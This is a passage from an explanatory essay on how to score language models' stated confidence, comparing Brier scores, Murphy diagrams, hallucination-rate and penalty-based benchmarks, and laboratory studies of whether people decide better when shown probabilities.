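For people with thresholds above 0.5, B is twice as useful as C, and A is no better on average than checking everything.

Restricting the range of thresholds leaves the score proper but not strictly proper, because it no longer penalizes every misstatement of confidence. If all thresholds are above 0.5, a model that believes its answer has a 30% chance of being right gets the same score whether it states 0%, 30% or 45%. The score therefore does not discourage misstatements that affect only users with thresholds outside the range.

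Changing the range of thresholds that a score covers can reverse a ranking of models. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but published thresholds for high risk range from 1.66% to 3%. One model, built around a threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the same model had the lowest loss, about 18% below the rest. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model best suited to deciding which women to offer tamoxifen.

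The two groups also disagree about which quantity to use as the fixed unit. Wu and colleagues use the same scale as net benefit, which counts each correct treatment as 1 for every patient. Averaging net benefit over all thresholds would give exactly their score. Flores and colleagues object that patients who fear side effects gain less from the same treatment. They prefer to fix the harm of an untreated disease and let the burden of treatment vary, as the Brier score does. The choice of unit doesn't change which model is better at a single threshold, so decision curve analysis works well when the threshold is known. When only a range of thresholds is known, an average over that range is more useful, provided the evaluator can defend both the range and the unit.

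### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the average loss at every threshold, with the threshold on the horizontal axis. Ehm and colleagues named this plot the Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. A lower curve is better. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) double the losses so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score.

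If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score, because each score is a weighted sum of the curve's heights. C's curve is never above A's, since their losses are equal up to a threshold of 0.7 and from 0.9 upwards, and A's are higher in between. If two curves cross, each forecaster does better than the other under some proper scores.

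Loveday and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology used the diagram to check the Bureau's thunderstorm forecasts for tropical waters in the summer of 2022–23. Meteorologists start from an automated forecast and adjust it by hand. Their day-ahead forecasts were at least as good as the automated ones at most thresholds, but worse for users with thresholds from 22% to 29%. The researchers trace this to the meteorologists' habit of capping many forecasts just below 30%, the point at which the official outlook changes from "possible" to "likely". The cap helped people who act at 30% or more but harmed those who act at slightly lower probabilities. A single Brier score would have shown an improvement without showing that some users were worse off.

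A Murphy diagram shows which users a forecast serves badly. As Dimitriadis and colleagues note, it can't identify what form the forecast's faults take, so it needs to be paired with a reliability diagram.

It can also mislead when used to compare language models. Its losses are measured relative to a perfect guide to each model's own answers, so a model gets no credit for answering more questions correctly. The loss curves of B and C cross at a threshold of 0.375, but C is the more useful assistant up to 0.5. To compare models that write their own answers, an evaluator should plot gains instead.

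### Users who don't take the number at face value

All these calculations assume that users compare the stated confidence directly with their own threshold. A user with a threshold of 0.8 who has learned that A's "90%" means 70% would check everything and gain 0 instead of losing 0.10. If all of A's users made this correction, they would do as well as C's users.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that the right measure of a classifier depends on how people use its scores. They compared two classifiers on the same data. When users took the scores at face value, the first classifier had an average loss of 0.328 and the second 0.231. When users used the scores only to rank the cases, then acted on a share of them set by their costs, the average losses were 0.188 and 0.248. The first classifier was better for these users because it ranked the cases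 well, but its probabilities were too poor to serve people who took them at face value as well as the second did.

A chatbot user who always checks the least confident fifth of the answers needs confidence scores that rank the answers well. The Brier score is the right average for users who take "90%" to mean a 90% chance that the answer is correct, as a newcomer would have to.

### When a better Brier score leads to worse decisions

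The Brier score is an average over users, so a change can improve it and still harm some of them. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested this with a common technique, averaging two of a model's reports. They invented 1,000 small populations for which they could calculate the exact probability of an event, and asked each model for that probability once as a direct yes/no question and once as a choice between two options. They tested Jev, the commercial decision model, an open decision model called Kev, and two versions of the small language model Qwen3.5-4B.

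In their setting, the user answers yes, answers no or defers. A wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and deferring incurs a loss of c, so the user answers only when yes or no has a probability of at least 1 − c.

In one case the true probability was 0.694, and Jev reported 0.84 to the direct question and 0.97 to the choice. If deferring carries a loss of 0.10, the user answers only when the report is 0.90 or above. The user therefore defers on the first report, losing 0.10, and answers yes on the second, with an expected loss of 0.306. Picking one of the reports at random gives an average loss of 0.203. The mean of the reports is 0.905, just above the threshold, so a user who relies on it answers yes and has an expected loss of 0.306. Yet the mean has the better expected Brier score, by 0.004, because averaging two reports p and p′ always improves that score by (p − p′)²/4 compared with picking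 one at random.

Over all 1,000 populations, averaging usually reduced losses compared with random picking. With a deferral cost of 0.10, it reduced them for three of the four models, including by 0.035 for Jev, and made no difference for the fourth. Across five deferral costs and four models, it raised the average loss in 3 of the 20 combinations. In all three, always deferring would have been better than either method, so a sensible user would not have relied on the model.

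A finer test with 99 costs found some at which averaging did worse for every model. At 25 combinations of model and cost, averaging did worse even though both methods beat always deferring, but each of these differences was small enough to be due to chance. Chen and Li did these analyses after collecting the data, and the models were small or specialized. Chen and Li also construct an example proving that such harm is possible even when both reports are arbitrarily close to the truth. Their experiment does not show that this harm happens often to users who have good reason to rely on a model.

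The evidence of harm was clearer for people who already used the better question. With a deferral cost of 0.10, averaging Jev's direct yes/no reports with the choice reports raised the average loss from 0.0965 to 0.0989, a difference too consistent to put down to chance. The guarantee about the Brier score doesn't cover this comparison, because it applies only to improvement over picking a report at random, not over using the better of the two.

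## How much should a measure of trustworthiness weigh accuracy against calibration?

A trust measure is a published score meant to show users how far they can rely on a model. Its designers must compare models that answer more questions correctly but overstate their confidence with models that answer fewer correctly but assign low confidence to their weak answers. There are four main designs: reporting accuracy and calibration separately, subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, giving the model a confidence threshold for answering, and combining a proper score with credit for right answers.

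Three kinds of model make good tests of these designs: one that is accurate but overconfident (Assistant A), one that always states its average accuracy as its confidence (Assistant C), and one that declines every question. The last is harmless but useless, so a measure should rank it below any model worth using and above any that does more harm than good.

| Measure | A | B | C | Declines everything |
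| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Right minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 100% | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Score at a confidence target of 75% | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows assume that each assistant withholds answers below 50% confidence, and the fifth that it withholds answers below 75%.

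### Separate figures for accuracy and calibration

Separate figures for accuracy and calibration are most helpful to someone trying to improve a model, because each problem needs a different fix. A developer can remove A's ECE of 0.20 by changing the confidence labels on its answers, but can raise B's accuracy only by making it better at answering questions.

Accuracy and ECE can mislead someone choosing a model. C is at least as good as A and B on both measures, so it ranks first whatever weight a reader gives each. But B is more useful to people with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. Neither measure reflects B's resolution, so no weighting of the two can account for it.

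Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields, reports accuracy together with a calibration error. The error is a root-mean-square version of ECE:

√( Σ (n_b / n) × (a_b − p_b)² ).

Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right and states 0% confidence has an error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

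Calibration error also depends heavily on accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the exam, every reported accuracy was below 30% and most calibration errors were above 70%. A model that always claims certainty and is right less than 30% of the time would produce this pattern. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported an accuracy of 59.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If a model with that accuracy always claimed certainty, its calibration error would be 40.9%. Its calibration would seem much improved, although it would be no better at recognizing its mistakes.

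Some measures divide trustworthiness into more parts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to the whole country.

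A calibration score would not show a reader that the chatbot had left out Scotland. But Full Fact's criteria do not test whether a chatbot's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Their transparency criterion includes communicating uncertainty, but a chatbot could express uncertainty in every answer without helping users identify the wrong ones. It could also be consistent by giving the same wrong answer every day, or avoid false claims by declining every question.

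### A fixed penalty for wrong answers

A fixed penalty combines right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in one number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of this kind for Artificial Analysis. Its score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where c is the number of right answers, i of wrong answers, p of partially right answers and a of abstentions. A right answer therefore earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and anything else earns 0. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

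With a penalty of 1, guessing raises the expected score when an answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, so the score suits users with a threshold of 0.5. If the three assistants withhold answers below 50% confidence, A and C each give 70 right and 30 wrong answers, while B gives 45 right and 5 wrong. All three score 40. The tie is correct for someone whose threshold is exactly 0.5, but it hides differences for users with other thresholds. The score also does not penalize A's overconfidence, because answers that are right 70% of the time are worth giving at this threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes, in discussing training, that each fixed penalty represents only one operating point.

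Two real models tied in this way in September 2026. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Of the questions it did not get right, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. That means Fable 5.1 answered about 23.8% of all questions wrongly, and Fable 5 about 22.0%. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net scores were level. A user who relied on every answer would have done better with Fable 5.1 if their threshold was below 0.5, and with Fable 5 if it was higher.

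A model that declines everything scores 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. This order is right for a user with a threshold of 0.5, even though a model that never answers is useless, because that user would have done better to look up every answer than to rely on any of the other 33 models. The questions were deliberately hard, so the same models could still have been useful for easier ones.

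### Choosing between the current leaders

Scores have since risen substantially. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still had a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

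A user can work out which leader to choose from the published figures. For Fable 5.1, an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 mean that 22% of its answers were wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures are the net score and the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that received a wrong answer:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Gemini's rate was 11%. If c is now the share of all questions it answered correctly, then c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54. This gives c = 0.586, so Gemini answered 4.6% of the questions incorrectly.

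| | Right | Wrong | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

With the same gains and losses as before (1 − t for a right answer, t for a wrong one), the two models are equally useful to a user with threshold t when

0.68(1 − t) − 0.22t = 0.586(1 − t) − 0.046t,

which gives t = 0.35. People with lower thresholds should choose Fable 5.1 and people with higher ones should choose Gemini 4 Carbon. Only about 76% of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were right, so a user with a threshold above 0.76 would do better to ignore it altogether. For Gemini 4 Carbon this limit is about 0.93.

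The calculation assumes that the user relies on every answer the model gives, looks up the answer when the model abstains, and gets nothing from a partially right answer. It also assumes that the user's questions resemble the benchmark's and that the models are as cautious in ordinary use as they are when the prompt tells them to abstain. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.38. If Fable 5.1 also gave well-calibrated confidence scores with good resolution, users could ignore its low-confidence answers and the crossing point would move up.

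### Hallucination rates and arbitrary weights

The hallucination rate is a poor measure of trust on its own. It is 100% for A and C, because they answer everything. It would also be 100% for a model that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly. B withholds 50 answers and gets 5 wrong, so its rate is 5/55, or 9%. A model that declines everything has a perfect rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the November leaderboard, at 4%, but did not make the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

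Artificial Analysis also uses the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations that it publishes as an overall ranking. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If c and i are the shares of right and wrong answers, a model gets

10c + 5(1 − i / (1 − c))

points out of a possible 15. This gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4. A and C get 7.0 each and B gets 9.0. A model that declines everything gets 5, the same as a model that answers everything and is right half the time.

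These weights can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 5. It gets 8 points for accuracy and 1.25 for its hallucination rate of 75%, or 9.25 in total. If it instead answered those 5 questions correctly, with the same 15 wrong, its hallucination rate would rise to 100% and its total would fall to 8.5. The change would help users at every threshold below 1, so no assumption about users' needs could justify the lower score.

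The weights also take little account of who is using the model. Artificial Analysis gives "Non-Hallucination" a weight of 5% in its finance index, the same as in the general index, although an invented figure could be far more expensive in a financial report than in a casual conversation.

### Stating the confidence target in the question

A test can cover more than one threshold by telling the model what a mistake will cost. Kalai and colleagues proposed these explicit confidence targets in 2025. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the target. If the model's best answer has probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

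q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when q exceeds t, so the model does best to answer when its chance of being right is above the target. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint gives it as 2, but the published version has the correct figure.)

The published version calls questions with a stated scoring rule "open rubric" questions. It also describes an equivalent rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns this rule into the one with penalties. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the rule without penalties in their experiments because its incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

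They tested targets of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The three assistants would score as follows if they answered whenever their stated confidence exceeded the target.

| Target | Penalty | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's overconfidence shows up at the 75% target, though it didn't with a penalty of 1. C's lack of resolution also hurts it at this target, because C has to decline every question while B can still answer half. A model that always abstains scores 0 at every target, even a target of 0, where it should have guessed.

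The results are sensitive to the choice of targets. Averaged over these four targets, B comes first with 0.325, followed by C with 0.275 and A with 0.225. If A had stated 91% instead of 90%, it would have answered every question at the highest target and scored −2.00 there, which would have taken its average below zero.

Stating the target in the prompt can also show whether a model lacks knowledge or is unwilling to guess. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right, got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt told both models that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had looked less knowledgeable because it had declined so many questions. Even by the original figures, o4-mini was better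 only for users with thresholds below about 0.08.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether stating the scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method generates two answers to a question, asks the same model whether they agree, and abstains if they don't. The researchers applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer judged on accuracy would have rejected it.

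When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, for example, Gemini's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The improvement in accuracy with no penalty is weaker evidence for the method, because the researchers changed the method for that case so that, when its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining. Without the method, all four models were badly overconfident even though the prompt stated the rule. They scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

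The main weakness of confidence targets is that users rarely state one, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could respond well to "abstaining earns 75% credit" in a test and still guess confidently when a user asks a question without stating a target. The design also treats every response as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no separate score for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1912". An evaluator also has to repeat each question for every new target, whereas a single stated confidence shows what the model should do at all of them.

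### A proper score combined with correctness

A proper score can assess a model's confidence directly, but it also has to give credit for right answers. ConfidenceBench ranks models by the Brier score alone. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues reported a score of 0.103 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and placed Claude first on the unrounded figures. Yet Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and Claude 76.0%. Accuracy minus the Brier score equals twice the average gain for users with evenly spread thresholds, and on that measure Gemini leads by 0.724 to 0.657.

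The Brier score also gives refusals too much credit. ConfidenceBench replaces each refusal with a random choice among the four options and a confidence of 25%. A model that refused every question would therefore have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, better than five of the 15 models tested. Its expected accuracy minus Brier score would be 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625, well below the 0.186 of the worst model tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

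Scoring refusals as random guesses can also be unfair to a model that knows the answer. Most refusals came on questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and most of those were for copyright reasons. A model that refuses for this reason is scored as if it didn't know the answer, when it may only be following its company's policy on quotation.

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows how the combined measure weighs accuracy (m) against calibration:

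accuracy − Brier score = m² + resolution − calibration error.

| Assistant | m² | Resolution | Calibration error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.49 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

C avoids A's penalty by stating its average accuracy, but earns nothing for resolution. A loses only 0.04 for overstating its confidence by 20 points. That penalty is too lenient for someone deciding about medicines, because the measure gives as much weight to a user with a threshold of 0.1 as to one with a threshold of 0.9.

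The total is also hard for the public to interpret. Readers can understand 70 right answers out of 100, but a total of 0.45 gives them little help in deciding whether to check the next answer.

### What fixes the exchange rate

We can express the trade-off in points of accuracy. Imagine an assistant that truthfully gives every answer the same confidence, as C does. How accurate would it have to be to match the usefulness of A or B?

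Suppose its accuracy is m, where m is at least 0.5. Its average gain is m − 0.25 for users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, m²/2 for those spread from 0 to 1, and (m − 0.5)² for those spread from 0.5 to 1. Setting these equal to the average gains from A, B and C gives the following equivalent accuracies.

| Thresholds spread evenly over | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 70% | 62% | 70% |
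| 0 to 1 | 67% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 50% | 78% | 70% |

A's overconfidence doesn't hurt users with low thresholds, because they would rely on its answers anyway. It is as bad as losing 3 points of accuracy for users spread over the whole range of thresholds, and 20 points for the strictest half. B's ability to identify its weak answers helps these three groups as much as 2, 7 and 18 more points of accuracy would.

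The right weighting of accuracy against calibration therefore depends on how much harm errors do to the model's users and how much effort checking takes them. A designer who chooses weights directly is still judging that harm and effort, but without stating the judgement or being able to check it. The weights may also suit nobody, as when a model loses points on the Intelligence Index for learning five more answers.

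Even if we know how thresholds are spread, we still have to choose a unit. That choice put B ahead of C under the Behavioral Alignment Score, and it is also a judgement about users' stakes.

### If nobody knows the stakes

An evaluator could reply that nobody knows how these costs are spread, and that separate figures at least let each user decide. The costs are hard to know, since even one person's threshold changes from question to question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They also note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with every threshold between 0 and 1.

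But separate figures help users choose well only if they are the right ones. For a model that either answers or declines, the shares of right and wrong answers are enough, as the comparison of Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 shows. Accuracy and ECE don't give users enough information, because on those figures C looks at least as good as B for everyone. For a model that states its confidence, an evaluator could publish the average gain at several thresholds, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

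Users can also choose between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 without knowing their exact stakes, as long as they know whether their threshold is above or below about 0.35. In the cost-loss model, the threshold is below 0.35 when the burden of checking an answer exceeds 65% of the harm from a wrong one. That might be true for a pub quiz question, but it is very unlikely for a question about a dose of medicine.

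Publishing separate figures won't stop people from ranking models by a single number. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations used by prominent leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They argue that extra tests for hallucination will change little as long as the main scores reward guessing. If developers are going to compete on a headline number, that number should rest on a stated range of thresholds that others can dispute.

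An evaluator can then recalculate the ranking for other plausible ranges and see which parts change. Among the three assistants, only B's position depends on the users' stakes. A never ranks above C, because C is at least as useful at every threshold.

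## Do people decide better when they are told how confident a model is?

In laboratory games about the weather, people usually make better decisions when they get probabilities. The evidence for language models is weaker, and two experiments found that information about a model's confidence did not make people's own answers more accurate. Estimates of potential forecast value assume that users always act at the right threshold. Real users may not know their threshold, and they often have their own opinion about the answer.

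### Salting roads in the laboratory

*A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) turned the cost-loss model into a game with real prizes. In the game, 51 students managed a company that keeps roads free of ice. Each night, a student could salt the roads for 1,000 tokens or risk a penalty of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens if the temperature fell below freezing.

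Everyone saw a temperature forecast and played three games of 30 nights. One group knew only that the forecasts were wrong by about 2°F on average. A second group also saw the standard error for each night, and a third saw both the standard error and the probability of freezing.

The first group's decisions had an expected profit of 14,180 tokens per game, compared with 15,590 for the second group and 15,840 for the third. The second and third groups also took less risk. Showing the probability as well as the standard error made no significant difference, and no group saw the probability alone.

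The researchers used expected profit because actual profit depends partly on luck. The groups' actual profits were almost the same, at 14,530, 14,530 and 14,690 tokens. Better information can therefore improve people's decisions even if they notice no benefit over 90 nights.

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, also concluded that probabilities help. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes larger experiments with a similar game. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and the penalty for not salting before a freeze was $6,000, so players should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

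The first experiment had 284 students after exclusions. One group saw only a temperature. Two others also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer's recommendation, which followed the 17% rule. The table gives the extra expected cost per night, compared with the best policy, for the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts.

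| Information with the temperature | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $140 | $521 |
| Recommendation | $127 | $459 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

The probabilities reduced the extra cost by about a third. But among the 134 students who started with the less accurate forecasts, the type of information made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. These students may have learned to disregard the numbers while the forecasts were less accurate.

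Few students worked out the right threshold. Of the 155 who saw a percentage or frequency, only two said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty. Among those who reported a threshold, the average was 31% for students shown percentages and 27 days out of 100 for students shown frequencies. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who were shown that chance salted less often than students who were not. Seeing an accurate number made their decisions worse in this range because a chance of about 20% seemed too low to act on.

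The recommendation alone didn't significantly improve decisions, and a second experiment found that explaining the rule behind it didn't help either. A third experiment tested 170 students. Those who saw the recommendation and a percentage had average costs of $1,034 per night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. No group in that experiment saw the percentage alone, so it is unclear how much the recommendation added.

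### When people ignore false alarms

The standard cost-loss model also assumes that people obey warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, studied what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people less willing to respond.

Suppose a forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability of a harmful event exceeds w, and people act on a share q of the warnings. Let c be the cost-loss ratio, C/L. If the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average expense, as a fraction of L, is

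1/2 − q[(1 − w²)/2 − c(1 − w)].

The first term is the expense if nobody ever acts. The bracket is what the warnings would save, minus the cost of protection, if everyone obeyed them. If q is constant, the best threshold is the usual one, w = c.

Roulston and Smith then assumed that people obey more often when warnings are more selective. They used the simplest such rule, q = w, in which the fraction of warnings people obey equals the probability at which the forecaster warns. If c is 0.1 and the forecaster warns at 10%, people obey a tenth of the warnings and the average expense is 0.46L. Warning at 59% reduces the expense to 0.33L, the lowest possible under this rule. If people obeyed every warning, warning at 10% would reduce it to 0.095L.

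When protection costs almost nothing, the saving is w(1 − w²)/2. This is greatest when 1 − 3w² = 0, which gives a threshold of 1/√3, or about 58%. Roulston and Smith point out that Britain's severe weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings.

The size of the benefit depends on how people respond to false alarms, and Roulston and Smith assumed this response instead of measuring it. When they modeled rare events and people who strongly dislike false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average expense by less than 5%. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, and a forecaster can seldom be that certain of a rare event.

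LeClerc tested whether people respond better to fewer false alarms, using a game in which 354 students decided whether to salt roads, with a cost-loss ratio of 20%. Raising the probability of freezing at which the students were advised to salt from 20% to 30% changed the average cost per night from $1,050 to $1,033, which was not a significant difference. Keeping the threshold at 20% and also showing students the probability of freezing reduced the cost to $991. However, the higher threshold reduced false alarms only from 64% to 60% of the recommendations, so this was a weak test of the effect of false alarms.

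A chatbot that warns users to check nearly every answer may have the same problem. If it gave the warning only with its most doubtful answers, users might check those answers more often. It could still show an accurate probability with every answer.

### What people infer from a chatbot's answer

When a chatbot doesn't state a probability, users have to judge its reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by 2026.

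The researchers compared these estimates with confidence scores calculated from the models' token probabilities, which participants didn't see. People's estimates were less well calibrated, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. They were also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher token-based score than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for people's estimates and 50% for guessing.

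A second experiment varied how sure the models' answers sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in answers that sounded surer and in answers with longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra text didn't help people recognize errors. They were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none.

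Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's token-based confidence. People's estimates in these cases were better calibrated, and better separated right answers from wrong ones, than their estimates from the models' default explanations. This supports matching the wording to the model's confidence, although the researchers simulated such a system from existing responses instead of testing it on new people.

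People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. Participants also could not pay for a correct answer, so the results are weak evidence of how useful confidence is to someone who can look things up.

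Checking doesn't always help, though. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with a language model's help. They were right 65.7% of the time without information about the model's uncertainty, and 61.7% to 64.8% of the time with it, depending on which of three kinds they saw. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the model's estimates may have been overconfident and the questions too hard. One participant reported carefully checking answers with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The cost-loss calculation for chatbots assumes that checking always finds the right answer, so it may overstate the value of the model's confidence on questions like these.

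*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 methods of estimating language models' uncertainty and argues that current practice is poorly suited to helping people make decisions. It criticizes researchers for optimizing metrics that don't necessarily indicate how useful an estimate will be. It also objects to considering only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, because a question can be uncertain for other reasons, such as ambiguity. The paper did not test users, but its argument fits the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which better-calibrated judgements did not produce better answers.

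### When users have their own opinion

Calibrated confidence can also mislead people who combine it with their own judgement. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that, in some situations, users who consistently trust higher confidence more cannot make the best decisions, even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Assistant B can show how this happens. Suppose its user finds some answers plausible and others doubtful before looking at B's confidence.

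| B's stated confidence | User's impression | Answers | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Plausible | 40 | 40 |
| 90% | Doubtful | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | Plausible | 40 | 9 |
| 30% | Doubtful | 10 | 6 |

B's totals at each confidence level are unchanged, so it is still perfectly calibrated. The user's impression is slightly informative, since 61% of the plausible answers are right, compared with 55% of the doubtful ones. But among the doubtful answers, those marked 30% are right more often than those marked 90%. A user with a threshold of 0.55 should therefore rely on the doubtful answers marked 30% and check those marked 90%, but users wouldn't think to do this.

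Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence "human-aligned" if the chance of being right falls only when the model's confidence or the user's own confidence falls. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the model's confidence separately for each level of the user's confidence. In this example, this would change the doubtful answers now marked 90% to 50%, and those now marked 30% to 60%. The method requires information about the user's confidence.

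*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the drawn card was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by controlling which cards people saw, while keeping the AI perfectly calibrated.

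When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the worst-aligned group. However, the groups saw different selections of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also adjusted the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned group, using data from 302 other participants. This is closer to what a developer could do, and it increased the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points.

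Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to combine the two opinions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can find the best decision policy more efficiently when alignment is perfect. Data from two studies of people suggest that this advantage can persist despite some misalignment. The benefit for chatbot users is still uncertain, because an ordinary chatbot rarely has information about how plausible its answer seems to the reader.

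### Should a model overstate its confidence?

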